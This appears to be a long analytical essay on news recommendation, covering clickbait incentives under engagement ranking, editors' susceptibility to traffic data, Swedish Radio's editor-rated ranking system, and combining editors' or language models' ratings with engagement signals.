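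The second, more surprising result is that making tricks more expensive lowers the average quality of what people consume. The winning item comes from the creator who spends more, whose budget averages two thirds. When tricks are free, that whole budget goes into quality, so average quality is 0.67. It falls to 0.47 when tricks cost 0.2 and to 0.28 when they cost 0.5. Creators use fewer tricks as the cost rises, but they also cut quality, because they were investing in it mainly to offset the tricks.

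The paper concludes that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, as X has done, because creators would then waste less effort working out how to game them. In the paper's example, though, readers would gain nothing. Average quality is highest when tricks take no effort, but creators also use more tricks, so the item is still worth zero to the reader. This result is a weak reason to publish the formula, and a reason to be careful about judging a feed by quality alone.

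This is not an argument against penalising clickbait either, since a penalty reduces the credit that tricks earn, not the effort they take. In the example, a mild penalty would not change what creators make. If the platform gave tricks half as much credit as quality, they would still earn 0.5 for 0.2 units of effort, a better return than quality offers. Creators would stop using tricks only once the credit fell below 0.2. A company that tried a small penalty and saw no response from publishers could wrongly conclude that penalties don't work.

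The third result compares engagement ranking with recommending items at random. Under random recommendation, effort doesn't improve a creator's chances, so creators put no effort into quality or tricks, and every item has its no-effort value of 0.5. Under engagement ranking, competition reduces the average value to readers to about 0.002. Ranking by quality alone would give readers an average of 1.17.

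This depends on items made without effort being worth something. A holiday snapshot may be, but an unresearched report on a pension fund is probably worth nothing. When $\alpha$ is zero or negative, the two methods tie, and readers get nothing from either. Readers' tolerance also matters. In a variant of the model based on watch time, engagement ranking beats random choice in some constructed cases with two kinds of reader and loses in others.

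Differences between readers can even make engagement ranking bad at producing engagement. If readers fall into many groups with very different tolerance for tricks, each creator has to aim at one group and can expect only a small share of the audience, so it invests little. With ten groups and free tricks, the average quality consumed can be as low as 0.1, compared with 0.67 under quality ranking. With enough groups, total engagement can also be lower than it would be under quality ranking. (With identical readers this never happens.)

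The model's least realistic assumption is that readers know an item's value before they open it. Clickbait depends on readers not knowing this. In the model, readers at worst gain nothing, whereas YouTube's disappointed tennis fan ended up worse off. The authors suggest reading the condition on $u$ as a decision to quit the platform. This fits clickbait better, although people usually put up with several bad items before they quit.

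### Angry tweets and likes

Immorlica and colleagues checked the first result, that quality and tricks rise together, on tweets from Milli and colleagues' survey of Twitter users. The survey's 1,730 participants had rated how angry each tweet's author seemed, on a scale from 0 to 4. Immorlica and colleagues used anger as a proxy for tricks and the number of likes (then called favourites) as a proxy for quality. The table gives the rank correlations, which measure whether angrier tweets also tended to get more likes.

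| Tweets | Engagement-ranked feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.131 | 0.086 |
| Political | 0.092 | 0.138 |
| Not political | 0.048 | 0.004 |

The correlations are all positive but weak, and all but the last are statistically significant. In the ranked feed, the correlation is higher for all tweets together than for political or non-political tweets alone. Part of it must therefore reflect a difference between the two kinds, most likely that political tweets are both angrier and more liked.

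The bigger difficulty is that likes are themselves a form of engagement. The model assumes that tricks raise engagement, so if anger attracts likes directly, angry tweets will get more of them even if their authors put no extra work into quality. Independent quality ratings from editors or fact-checkers could show whether the extra likes reflect quality or anger. The data also come from one ranking system at one time, so they can't show whether quality falls when tricks take more effort, or whether random recommendation would serve readers better.

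### Editors who see the clicks

An independent quality rating would be useful on any platform, but the people best placed to give one also see traffic figures at work. *News selection criteria in the digital age* (Welbers, Van Atteveldt and colleagues, 2016) tested whether those figures affect what newspapers cover. The study followed the print and online editions of five national Dutch newspapers for six months and compared the most-viewed articles with what the newspapers published next.

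Welbers and colleagues compared storylines, meaning running stories such as a trial or a strike. They used cross-lagged analysis to test whether views of a storyline predicted its later coverage, after allowing for the coverage it was already getting. They found that storylines with most-viewed articles were more likely to get attention in later reporting. Yet in interviews, editors described using clicks to select news as a conflict with professional norms.

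Because the clicks came before the coverage, it is less likely that coverage was simply producing the clicks, but both could still have a common cause. When a bank fails, readers rush to the first report, and over the next few days there is far more to report. Clicks would then predict coverage even in a newsroom with no traffic figures. Controlling for past coverage only partly solves this, since the first day's coverage can't reflect what the bank's creditors will do on the third.

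Other newsroom studies have similar findings, with exceptions. *Audience Clicks and News Placement*, a study of three American news sites, found that clicks affected where editors later placed stories, and that the effect grew stronger as the day went on. *Up or Out?* (Riemann and Ehrlich, 2025) cites an observational study in which articles with signs of popularity stayed longer on American home pages but not on German ones. It also describes editors who take a popular article down because enough people have read it.

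Experiments remove the problem of the common cause. Riemann and Ehrlich gave 412 German-speaking journalists articles about politics, culture or consumer advice, with traffic figures that were above average, average, below average or missing. Journalists were more likely to keep an article on the page when its figures were high. They were also more likely to take down consumer advice than politics or culture. In an earlier experiment that Lamot (2019) ran with Peter Van Aelst on 136 Flemish political journalists, traffic figures affected where participants placed soft news but made little difference to hard news. These choices were hypothetical, and participants faced no pressure from an advertising department, so the effect at work could well be larger.

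Even a modest influence of engagement on editors' ratings would matter if a recommender used those ratings to correct for clicks. For example, an editor's rating might be a weighted average of her own judgement and an article's engagement, both measured in standard deviations from the mean. Suppose a piece of clickbait is 3 above average on engagement and 2 below average in her own judgement. If engagement has 20% of the weight, she rates the article 1 below average. At 40% she rates it exactly average, so her rating no longer corrects for clicks on the kind of article that most needs it.

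The usual check, which compares her ratings with engagement, would not catch this. If her own judgement has a correlation of 0.3 with engagement, her ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with it when engagement gets 20% of the weight, and 0.71 when it gets 40%. A newsroom that ran this check would conclude that clicks were a good guide to editorial value.

The Dutch study supports a weaker claim than this example requires. It concerns decisions about what to cover next, and an editor can order another article about a celebrity's divorce because readers want it while still rating the article as trivial. Following clicks can also be good judgement, since heavy interest in a new tax rule may show an editor that it affects more people than she had thought. The interviews also suggest that editors feel they ought to resist traffic figures, which might make them more independent of those figures when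 rating an article than when filling a home page.

For anyone training a recommender, then, an editor's explicit rating under stated criteria is probably safer to use than the position she gave a story, because there is evidence that clicks influence placement decisions. Ratings given before an article has any traffic are safer still because they can't reflect that article's clicks, though they can reflect years of watching which kinds of story do well. Researchers could measure how much seeing traffic figures changes ratings by having editors rate the same articles with or without the figures, assigned at random, as Riemann and Ehrlich did for decisions about what to take down.

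## Swedish Radio: ranking by editors' ratings

Sveriges Radio (SR), Sweden's public broadcaster, has its editors rate each news story before it has any traffic, and then orders its news by those ratings. Kocik reports in *Technology and values aligned* (2023) that about 350 stories a day go through this process. SR's experience also shows what happens when staff know that the ratings affect the order.

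### From three ratings to a score

SR cuts its news into clips of one or two minutes, which its app plays one after another in playlists. In 2020 it had about 40 playlists and matching web pages, including one for each of 26 local stations, and editors spent many hours reordering the stories by hand. Olle Zachrison, then head of digital news development, described the system that replaced this manual ordering on a London School of Economics blog.

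When a reporter files a clip, an editor on duty gives it three ratings. The first, magnitude, has four levels. An "extraordinary" story dominates the day. A "large" one is an SR exclusive, a major event or socially important news that concerns many people. A "standard" story offers new and relevant information, and a "light" one is narrower, more cheerful or merely curious. Zachrison told Hamburg Media School that editors choose a level by asking, for example, whether the news affects a lot of people and whether SR is first to report it.

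The second rating is for public service values, or "SR values". The editor considers whether the clip

- comes from an area or community that journalists rarely cover
- includes the distinctive voice of someone affected
- comes from a reporter on location
- conveys strong emotion
- tells its story compellingly in sound
- grew out of contact with listeners.

The third rating is for life span. Most clips get the standard life span, traffic and sports news gets a short one, and investigations and deep analysis get a long one.

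Software combines the three ratings into a single score, which starts to fall as soon as the clip is published. The clips in a playlist appear in order of their current scores.

### One clip's morning

In Zachrison's example, an important story that rates highly on SR values and has a standard life span might start with 25 points, which would put it at the top on a normal day. A couple of hours later, even a standard story with average SR values would pass it.

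The 25 points are his, but the other figures and the formula here are invented. Suppose that a clip's score halves every $h$ hours, so that a clip with starting score $s_0$ has, after $t$ hours,

$$s(t)=s_0\,2^{-t/h}$$

Let $h$ be 1 for a short life span, 3 for a standard one and 12 for a long one. Three clips come out at 07:00 and a fourth at 09:30.

| Clip | Life span | 07:00 | 08:00 | 09:00 | 09:30 | 12:00 |
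|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory closure | Standard | 25.0 | 19.8 | 15.7 | 14.0 | 7.9 |
| Investigation | Long | 20.0 | 18.9 | 17.8 | 17.3 | 15.0 |
| Blocked motorway | Short | 18.0 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Council budget | Standard | | | | 15.0 | 8.4 |

The factory closure leads at first, but its score falls faster than the investigation's, so the investigation passes it at about 08:17 without anyone changing either clip. At 09:30 an ordinary report on the council budget comes out with 15 points. The factory closure has 14 left and drops to third. If the budget report had come out before about 09:13, it would have started below the factory closure.

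Under this formula, two clips with the same life span stay in the same order because their scores halve together. The factory closure can rank above the budget again only if an editor intervenes. Zachrison told Hamburg Media School that editors can easily change a rating, for instance if a story turns out bigger than they first thought.

Gartry (2024), in *Protecting public interest journalism while personalising the news*, reports that some of SR's digital staff see the algorithm as a "straitjacket", and that some pin stories to the top or change their publication times. If an editor changed the factory closure story's publication time from 07:00 to 09:30, it would have 25 points again and return to the top.

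That may be good judgement, since the closure of a town's factory is just as important at half past nine. But the system uses publication time to measure freshness, so a false time makes an old clip look new, both in the app and in any later analysis of what people listened to. Pinning a story doesn't change its publication time. A list of pinned stories would also show whoever sets the formula where its rankings differ from the editors' judgement.

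### Svenska Dagbladet's two decisions

The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* used a simpler scheme. According to the publishing-software company Twipe, editors gave each finished article a news value from 1 to 5 and a short, medium or long lifetime. An algorithm then calculated a score from the two and placed the article on the front page. The paper's editor, Fredric Karén, said that the web editor had only these two decisions to make. He reported higher subscription revenue and profits, along with some cuts to the newsroom, but other changes at the paper may have contributed to all of these. Zachrison was managing editor there before he joined SR, which may explain why the two schemes are similar.

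*Svenska Dagbladet*'s editors could choose from 15 combinations, and they had to express a story's whole news value in a single number. The second rating at SR lets editors promote a small story because a reporter went to a village that nobody else covers. It also gives reporters more ways to raise a score, such as adding an emotional interview, whereas reporters at *Svenska Dagbladet* could only argue that a story was more newsworthy or would last longer.

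Gartry describes a Danish regional publisher that also tried lifetimes set by journalists, in its case for personalised news. Its algorithm did not recognise when an article was out of date, so its editors proposed that journalists give each article a lifetime. A report on a traffic accident, for example, would expire once the road had cleared. The publisher later abandoned the project except for a newsletter. Jannie Møller Hartley, one of the two researchers who had studied it, gave reasons that did not concern the lifetimes themselves: departments that worked separately, a lack of integration and support, and editorial concerns that nobody had answered.

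### When most stories are "standard"

SR's local desks were reluctant to use the whole scale. They rated most items "standard", which Zachrison said made it hard to produce a dynamic mix. When clips have identical ratings, the newest comes first, so a playlist full of them is in reverse chronological order.

The Fix's *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?* describes magnitude as the most important of the three ratings, but when two clips have the same magnitude, only SR values, life span and age affect their order. Such ties are more common when a desk uses the four levels unevenly. With invented shares of 80% standard, 10% large, 9% light and 1% extraordinary, two clips picked at random would have the same magnitude 66% of the time, compared with 25% if the desk used all four levels equally. The public service checklist may therefore have had more influence on the playlists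 than its designers intended.

The desks' ratings may have been accurate, since SR defines a standard story as an average one and most news is average. If a desk called a quarter of its stories "large" to spread the scores out, the ranking would be more varied but the ratings less truthful. A ranking has to put one story ahead of another, but SR's editors rate each story separately. Asking them to compare pairs of stories would separate the clips better, but would take time that the system was meant to save.

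Zachrison valued the arguments the ratings started. Editors asked why an investigation that had taken months was only "standard", and whether they could develop it into something "large". Finding out how many people the problem affects would improve the story. But months of work don't make a story important to listeners, and raising its rating to reward a colleague's effort makes the rating a worse guide to what should lead.

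### More listening for highly rated clips

SR has also compared the ratings with what people listen to. According to The Fix, an analysis of 32,600 clips found that those with both high news value and high SR values had 30–40% more listening. At least a year earlier, Kocik reported 28% more "engagement" for stories with SR values. The two figures cover different groups of clips, so they don't show that the advantage grew.

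The ratings also decide where a clip appears, and a prominent position brings a story extra traffic, so the popularity of these clips may not be an exception to the usual gap between what editors value and what audiences choose. The effect of position may be stronger in a playlist than on a homepage, since someone who presses play hears the first clip without having chosen it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one listener in ten stops after each clip, whatever it is about. If 100 people hear the first clip, 90 hear the second, 81 the third and 73 the fourth. The first clip has 37% more listeners than the fourth although nobody prefers it, so placing a clip three positions higher would account for the whole reported advantage.

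A bad lead story could even make the figure look better. If the first clip is so dull that 20 of its 100 listeners stop after it, the next three clips get 80, 72 and 65 listeners. The dull clip then has 54% more listeners than the fourth, but total listening across the four has fallen by 8%. SR would therefore need to check total listening as well as how the highly rated clips did.

Big stories also attract listeners however a broadcaster covers them, so analysts would have to compare clips of the same magnitude in the same position to isolate the effect of SR values. SR could get better evidence from an experiment that leaves SR values out of the score for a random group of listeners, or one that swaps neighbouring clips at random and compares how each does in both places. The German news site's test of its fourth position worked on the same principle.

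Prominence is a plausible explanation for much of the 30–40%, and possibly all of it. If so, the figure is weak evidence that listeners share the editors' values. The system would not be a failure, though, because SR wanted more people to hear these stories and moving them up the playlist is a reasonable way to achieve that.

### Reporters and the checklist

The ratings seem to have affected reporters as well as playlists. In 2020, Zachrison said SR's own evaluation had found that the system encouraged reporters to leave the office more often, and that he was particularly proud of this. He later told Gartry that he wanted staff to discuss SR values at the start of production, because "you can't slap on an affected voice, like, five minutes before publishing".

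*From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), an ethnography based on fieldwork at SR between 2018 and 2023, found a similar change. After SR introduced the system, reporters worked less from their desks and used sound more creatively, to give listeners a sense of a particular place and of someone being there. The study argues that the system affected the organisation mainly through what its categories rewarded, and only secondarily through the sorting. This fits the early ranking, when so many clips were rated standard that the software had little to sort.

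The manager has reasons to see his own project as a success, but an outside study also found a change in the same direction. The size of the change is less certain, because the local stations switched to automatic ranking in September 2020, during the pandemic, and reporters would probably have gone out more in the following years even without a checklist.

Managers also gave reporters advice that had less to do with public service. Torbjörn Rolandsson, whose 2023 dissertation draws on observations at SR over the same years, found that managers talked about distracted digital listeners to persuade journalists to make clips shorter, more direct and richer in appealing background sound. Concern about holding listeners' attention shaped the clips even though SR ranks its news by editors' ratings rather than audience data.

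### Ratings as a measure of staff

*Managing Public Service* (2022), by Rolandsson, Andreas Widholm and Jörgen Rahm-Skågeby, examines the project from the managers' side. The project was outwardly meant to automate the ranking, but the managers also used it to collect data about the newsrooms' work. This made the work easier to audit and helped to standardise how editors across SR judged the news. The managers had not planned these uses. By the time Zachrison spoke to Hamburg Media School, standardisation had become one of the system's stated purposes. He said the local stations could not have completely different ideas of what made a story really important.

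Some checking of this kind is necessary to keep scores comparable between stations. SR's national news team also uses the scores to find interesting stories from around the country, according to Radio World's *Sveriges Radio Receives EBU Tech Innovation Award*. If one station inflated all its scores by a fifth, its own playlist would not change, because every clip would rise in proportion. But in a list that mixes stations, with the invented halving time of three hours, its clips would outrank equally good ones that a stricter station published up to 47 minutes later.

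The editors who rate the clips work on the same desks as the reporters who made them. SR chose this arrangement because local editors know their audiences best, and because it should reduce any bias towards the big cities. It works less well once managers compare desks by their ratings, because editors' scores then affect how their own desks are judged. The 2026 ethnography describes a feedback loop in which data from the system made it easier for managers to audit the journalism continuously and to intervene.

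Carina Tenor's doctoral thesis on metrics in Swedish newsrooms, introduced in Karlstad University's *When numbers govern the news*, compares these metrics to the 1990s reforms that brought performance targets into healthcare, education and social services. Journalists, like nurses and teachers, have professional ideals that measurable data doesn't always reflect. SR's ratings are unusual because they are an attempt to record those ideals. A reporter can dismiss a click count as crude more easily than a count of how often she interviewed the people affected.

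### Intended effect or Goodhart's law?

SR's reporters changed what they made, as SR wanted. This would be an example of Goodhart's law only if the ratings became a worse guide to the journalism they are meant to reward. Some items on the checklist are more vulnerable to this than others.

Reporting from a neglected village is hard to fake. A reporter who goes there only to improve her score has still been there, and may come back with a story that nobody at the office knew about. Sound is easier to collect without learning anything. Thirty seconds of machinery recorded at a factory gate will make the reporter seem close to events. Adding such a recording just to raise a score would be an example of the causal variant of Goodhart's law.

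The checklist can also miss useful reporting. Suppose a reporter has 90 seconds for a story about hospital waiting times. She could compare every hospital in the region and explain why the queues have grown, or she could interview a patient who has been lying in a corridor for 11 hours. The interview could satisfy four of the six items: an affected voice, a reporter on location, strong emotion and compelling sound. The comparison might satisfy none, although only the comparison tells listeners whether the patient's experience is typical. A longer clip could include both, but managers were asking for shorter ones.

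SR has some protection against this. The comparison could still count as "large" if it were an exclusive, and it might get a long life span. SR also has good reasons to value presence. Radio depends on sound, and the company says in *Public service-redovisning 2025* (2026) that authentic accounts from the scene are particularly important in its foreign coverage as a counterweight to disinformation.

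So far, the evidence suggests that getting reporters out of the office is the intended effect and a welcome one. Goodhart's law is a more serious risk for emotion and sound, and auditing increases that risk by giving staff a personal reason to care about their ratings. But no divergence has been demonstrated. Local desks at first rated nearly everything "standard", which was, if anything, the opposite of inflation.

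SR could test for a divergence with the clips it already has. Editors from other stations could rate a random sample from each year without seeing the original ratings or the dates. If the original ratings had risen over the years but the new ones had not, the desks would have become more generous. If both had risen, reporters would be producing more of what the checklist describes. To find out whether this made the journalism better, the editors would also have to rate something that isn't on the checklist, such as how completely each clip explains its subject.

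In its 2025 report, SR says it must not introduce measures that risk creating incentives that conflict with its other duties. But its funding conditions for the same period required it to develop measurable indicators of the quality and distinctiveness of its programmes. SR could be tempted to base these indicators on an archive of editors' ratings for public service values.

### Editors' control in 2025 and 2026

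People still do much of the work of presenting SR's digital news. Since 2024, about 40 staff around the country have run a publishing desk for local digital news from 05:00 to 23:00 every day, and a separate desk manages the app's start page around the clock. It is unclear how much of the order still depends on the ratings. The local desk's task is to attract more people to the app's content, which involves more than ranking, so its size doesn't show that automation failed to save time.

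Other news organisations also combine software with editors' control, though usually by other means. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine organisations, none of them SR. The nine included the BBC, *Der Spiegel*, the *Los Angeles Times* and Schibsted, the group whose publishing system *Svenska Dagbladet* used. Seven personalised some of what they offered. Another had recently dropped personalisation after six months, partly because it went against the organisation's ethos. Editors had a central role at all but the two news aggregators, which still had rules based on their organisations' values. The researchers spoke only to technical and product staff, and editors might report having less control than those staff described.

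Almost all the interviewees said such "business rules" were crucial. Some work like SR's short life span, such as one that makes weather stories expire. Others prevent embarrassing combinations. One recommender linked news of arson attacks at a New York synagogue to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day, and editors told the engineers that the link might be inappropriate. Another organisation removes political programmes from recommendations based on what someone has liked, because it doesn't want to promote a political view. Its teams had each written their own version of that rule, so similar recommenders could behave differently.

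Once written, a rule needs no editor to rate each story, and it gives reporters little to aim at. But a rule that excludes or expires stories can't decide which of two acceptable ones matters more. For that, an organisation needs ratings of some kind, whether from editors or from software. (The news site YEP News is testing a "Public Service Algorithm" that preselects from thousands of articles a day.)

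Three organisations had built dashboards so that editors and engineers could see together how the recommender behaved. One interviewee had used a dashboard to show colleagues that "in fact, we are not doing what you asked". SR's managers learned from their data what reporters were doing, whereas this dashboard tracked the software, so a reporter would have gained nothing by changing her story to suit it.

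## Predicting editors' ratings and combining them with behaviour

SR's editors can rate every story by hand because SR publishes only about 350 a day. *Public Service Algorithm* (Mel and Noir, 2025) describes an exchange between European public broadcasters that takes in about 2,000 stories a day in many languages. At one minute per story, rating them all would take 33 hours of editors' time a day. Logging behaviour for all these stories takes almost no extra work, but editors can rate only the few they have time to read. To use both signals, a service has to have a model score the remaining stories, either by training it on the rated ones or by giving it the editors' criteria.

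### Learning from homepages

Editors already rank stories when they lay out a homepage, so old homepages are a large and free record of their judgement. For *NewsHomepages*, Welsh, Kaz and colleagues (2025) collected 363,340 snapshots of more than 3,000 news homepages, taken twice a day, and used software to find each article's size and position. They trained a separate model for each of 31 outlets on pairs of neighbouring articles. Each model was given the text of both articles as it appeared on the page, without dates or authors' names, and predicted which one the editors had made more prominent.

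Accuracy ranged from 57% to 82% at the 13 outlets with published results. Because one answer was often more common than the other, these figures are best compared with the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. At the *Denver Post*, the model was right 74% of the time, compared with about 60% for this baseline. But at Breitbart, Ars Technica and the *Wall Street Journal*, the study's other figures imply that the baseline would have done about as well as the model, or better.

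Welsh and colleagues also used each outlet's model to sort other outlets' articles. The models for right-leaning Breitbart and left-leaning *Mother Jones* produced more similar rankings than most pairs did, which surprised the researchers. Since the Breitbart model had learned so little about Breitbart's own layout, the similarity may have a superficial cause, such as both models ranking longer text higher, which takes up more space on a page. The researchers acknowledge that they could not check the models' rankings because no editor had ranked the same lists.

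Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, used archived homepages and took more care to remove misleading clues. They used AUC to measure how well a model could pick out the more prominent articles, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. An early model scored 0.98, but the score fell to about 0.75 after they balanced the topics so that disasters no longer competed with lifestyle pieces. A separate measurement, on 71,693 pairs of articles that shared a homepage, gave about 0.65. Comparing articles across all the homepages gave only 0.55, probably because a story that leads on a quiet day might come tenth on a busy one.

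The 0.65 is lower than what a newsroom could achieve, because a model used in practice could also use the topic. It is a fair estimate for the harder task of choosing between two political stories on the same morning.

The researchers also asked annotators to explain the articles' placement. The annotators could account for 69–90% of the placements with classic news values such as timeliness, impact, proximity and conflict. Spangher and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the model and that editors' reasons can be put into words. But explaining a placement is much easier than predicting it, because almost any lead story is timely or has some impact. A stricter test would hide the layout and ask the annotators which article came first.

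Homepage placement is also a doubtful label for editorial judgement, because clicks influence where editors place stories. A model that predicted placement perfectly would have learned some of the readers' preferences as well as the editors'.

### Asking a language model for a rating

A newsroom can instead write its criteria into a prompt and ask a language model to score each story. Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025) tried this in *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*. Five OpenAI models read trade articles, picked out examples of newsrooms using generative AI, and rated each example's newsworthiness from 1 to 5. The prompt listed timeliness, impact, controversy and general appeal as criteria. Three of the researchers rated 75 of the same examples by hand.

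The models came within one point of the researchers' average on 72–92% of the leads and matched it exactly on 14–46%. But giving every lead the same middling score would have come within one point roughly 86% of the time, because the researchers' averages varied so little (standard deviation about 0.67). By squared error, that constant score would have beaten all five models. The correlations, between 0.23 and 0.52, are better evidence that the models could tell stronger leads from weaker ones. The researchers hardly agreed with one another either (kappa between 0.03 and 0.29).

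The team then ran the system on live news for a week. It extracted 274 leads from 89 articles, and a reporter on the beat rated a random sample of 20. This time the model came within one point of the reporter's rating only 47% of the time. It overrated vague descriptions of new technology, such as "AI-driven investigative tools", and underrated plainer projects that had changed how a newsroom worked. A reporter who has followed the subject for a year knows which announcements have come to nothing, but that information is seldom in the articles. Each daily run cost about 15 cents, and the sample included three leads that were new to the reporter and rated highly by them. The system is useful for filtering out weak leads, but not for choosing a main story.

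The broadcasters' Public Service Algorithm applies the same method to their whole exchange. A language model scores every article from 0 to 5 on four values:

- in-depth analysis
- diversity, meaning stories about under-reported communities
- relevance across borders
- a forward-looking approach, meaning constructive answers to common problems.

Each value has its own prompt, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a score. According to yepnews.eu's *The Public Service Algorithm (PSA)*, editors can read the reasoning and change the scores, and their changes help improve the system. None of the four values measures urgency, so a flood warning could score close to zero on all of them.

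To test the method, Mel and Noir had 27 editors rate 30 randomly chosen articles, although many editors rated only some of them. Eight language models, all since superseded, rated the same articles in English. The two best models each picked four of the editors' top five. (The paper gives this as 75%, which is impossible with five articles.) Random picks would match fewer than one on average, so four is a good result, though 30 articles make a small test. The other six models picked two or three. Six of the eight models put the same article in their top five although the editors had not, so averaging the models' scores would not have removed that mistake.

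Editors' corrections improve such a system unevenly. An editor who works from the highest-scoring stories will notice a dull one near the top and lower its score, but will never see the excellent reports that the model scored at 1. To find those, someone has to read a random sample of the stories the model rejected.

### Asking a model and training one

A prompt describes what editors say they value, but their decisions may follow other rules. Research on clicks suggests how much this can matter. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) used Upworthy's archive of headline tests to ask a small language model which of two headlines readers would click. The model was right 53.7% of the time before training and 86.5% after training on real clicks from earlier tests. Opus 5.5, a far larger model from Anthropic, was right 72.1% of the time when prompted without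 this training.

The untrained model had plausible but mistaken ideas about readers. It favoured headlines that asked a question, for example, although questions lowered clicks.

Training helped less on other tasks. In predicting clicks on a news site, the trained model only matched an untrained one that had the reader's history, and no text-only model predicted how long people would watch a video much better than chance. The headline pairs were also relatively easy, because the researchers kept only those with a clear winner.

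If what holds for clicks also holds for editors' ratings, a newsroom would do better to train a model on past ratings than to refine its prompt. The amount of data needed may be manageable, since Jung and An trained on about 7,500 sets of headlines and SR's editors rate that many stories in about three weeks. But ratings would teach a model less per example, because each records one editor's opinion on a busy shift, while a headline's click rate combines the choices of many readers.

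A cheaper compromise is to have a large language model label thousands of examples and then train a small classifier on its labels. Andersen's *The Learnability Hierarchy of News Values* did this for ten news values, using sentences from Danish news. The classifiers learned unexpectedness and impact well. They were worst at eliteness, the high status of the people or institutions in a story. Unexpectedness often depends on a single word, such as "surprising" or "conversely", while recognising eliteness takes some knowledge of who matters in Denmark.

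With this method, errors in the language model's labels carry over to the classifier. On 700 sentences, the language model's labels correlated at 0.69 with a human annotator's. A classifier that correlated at 0.7 with the language model's labels would correlate at only about 0.5 with the human's, if its errors were unrelated to the language model's.

### Ranking, filtering and testing with ratings

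A service can add a rating to its ranking score, require a minimum rating before an item can appear, or use ratings only to test the system.

*Aftenposten* includes the news values its journalists assign to articles in the ranking score, but gives them little influence. According to *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, the component that combines news value with the article's age fell from a quarter of the score to a fifth when the newspaper added personalisation. A new article with the highest news value can therefore gain at most 20 out of 100 points from this component, while recent clicks can contribute 40. A team that included a deputy manager from the news desk chose these weights by judgement and regularly reviewed the results with the newsroom.

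If articles must meet a minimum rating, high engagement can't make up for a low one. This suits faults such as fabrication or gore, which should rule an article out however many clicks it gets. But a strict filter, such as requiring all three of Gunosy's raters to choose an article, may pass only about 18 articles a day, which leaves a recommender little to personalise.

Filters also depend on the level of the scores, whereas a ranking depends only on their order. Mel and Noir expect editors to use the Public Service Algorithm's scores as a threshold, but in their study one editor's diversity ratings averaged 0.18 and another's averaged 3.2. The language models also differed from one another, and in Hagar and colleagues' test they tended to score higher than people. If a broadcaster switched to a model that gives higher scores, the number of stories above its threshold could double without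 any change in the journalism. It would have to reset the threshold each time it changed models, using articles its editors had already rated.

*Incorporating Editorial Feedback in the Evaluation of News Recommender Systems* (2024) uses feedback from editors at Norway's TV 2 as a test set. The editors assessed how articles relate to one another, and the researchers compared a simple recommender's suggestions with these assessments instead of with clicks. The recommender turned each article's title, opening paragraph or full text into a list of numbers and suggested the articles with the most similar numbers. The researchers call the results promising. An editor may consider a background report the best companion to a story even if few readers would open it, and a test based on clicks would count that recommendation as a failure. However, feedback on which articles belong together doesn't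 help to decide which should lead the page.

For *Like a Skilled DJ* (Kolb, Nalis and Neidhardt, 2023), twelve editors at the Austrian weekly *Falter* judged recommendations to accompany their own articles. They saw four at a time and picked the best and the worst. An item's score was the share of times an editor chose it as best minus the share of times as worst. Because the editors had to choose, they couldn't call everything "standard", as SR's local desks once did. Their answers were consistent, with an average correlation of 0.785 between rankings from two halves of the same editor's answers. A standard text-matching system's ranking had a correlation of only about 0.2 with theirs. But each editor judged recommendations for his or her own articles, so the 0.785 doesn't show that two editors would agree.

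A test set that stays out of the training data gives reporters and publishers no target to optimise for, but it doesn't improve any pages until someone acts on the results.

*What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* reports that the team behind POPROX, a live news recommender for academic experiments, found few directly relevant methods in published research for combining a curated "Top News" section with a personalised one. The POPROX newsletter therefore relies on the Associated Press to supply sound articles and personalises the choice among them. A newsletter with several sections would also be hard to evaluate, because the usual accuracy measures assume a single list.

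### Choosing the weights

Suppose, as an invented example, that a newsroom has two predictors of editorial value $V$ for every article. Engagement $E$ has a correlation of 0.3 with it, as in the earlier example of 10,000 articles. A model's predicted rating $R$ has a correlation of 0.6, a little above the best that Hagar and colleagues' models achieved. The two predictors have a correlation of 0.2 with each other. If everything follows a joint normal distribution and is measured in standard deviations, the best weights for predicting $V$ are

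$$w_E=\frac{0.3-0.2\times0.6}{1-0.2^2}\approx0.19,\qquad w_R=\frac{0.6-0.2\times0.3}{1-0.2^2}\approx0.56$$

Each numerator is a predictor's own correlation minus the part the other predictor already accounts for. The weighted sum has a correlation of $\sqrt{0.3\times0.1875+0.6\times0.5625}\approx0.63$ with editorial value. The top 1% of any normally distributed score averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the articles chosen this way average $2.67\times0.63$, or about 1.67, standard deviations above the mean on editorial value.

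| Ranking | Weight on engagement | Weight on rating | Average editorial value, top 1% | Average engagement, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement alone | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 2.67 |
| Rating alone | 0 | 1 | 1.60 | 0.53 |
| Best for editorial value | 0.19 | 0.56 | 1.67 | 1.27 |
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1.55 | 2.06 |
| Best for both goals equally | 1.19 | 0.56 | 1.31 | 2.45 |

Adding engagement to the rating raises editorial value only slightly, from 1.60 to 1.67, but more than doubles average engagement. An editor who cares only about quality can therefore accept the engagement term without losing editorial value.

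The weights change if readers' interest is a goal too. In the third row, engagement earns its 0.19 only as a clue to editorial value. If the newsroom also wants engagement for its own sake, and counts a standard deviation of it as highly as one of editorial value, it adds a full 1 to that weight. Editorial value then falls to 1.31. The equal weights in the fourth row are a milder compromise. They give up 0.12 of editorial value compared with the best ranking for it, and gain 0.79 of engagement. Near the best weights, small changes cost little, so a newsroom doesn't have to know the correlations exactly. It does have to decide how much readers' interest should count, and no correlation can settle that. (The example also takes engagement as a fair measure of interest, which clickbait is enough to refute.)

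A filter is less efficient than a weighted sum here. Suppose the newsroom removes the half of its articles with the lowest predicted ratings and ranks the rest by engagement. If it shows as many articles as before, they average 1.04 on editorial value and 2.55 on engagement. A weighted sum set to give the same engagement would average 1.19 on editorial value. The sum does better because it still favours very good articles over good ones, a difference the filter ignores once both have passed.

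The filter handles extreme cases better than the weighted sum. With the weights in the last row, an article 4 standard deviations above average on engagement and 2 below average on predicted rating still ranks in the top 1%. Any sensible minimum rating would exclude it. A newsroom can use a low minimum to remove the worst articles and a weighted sum to rank the rest.

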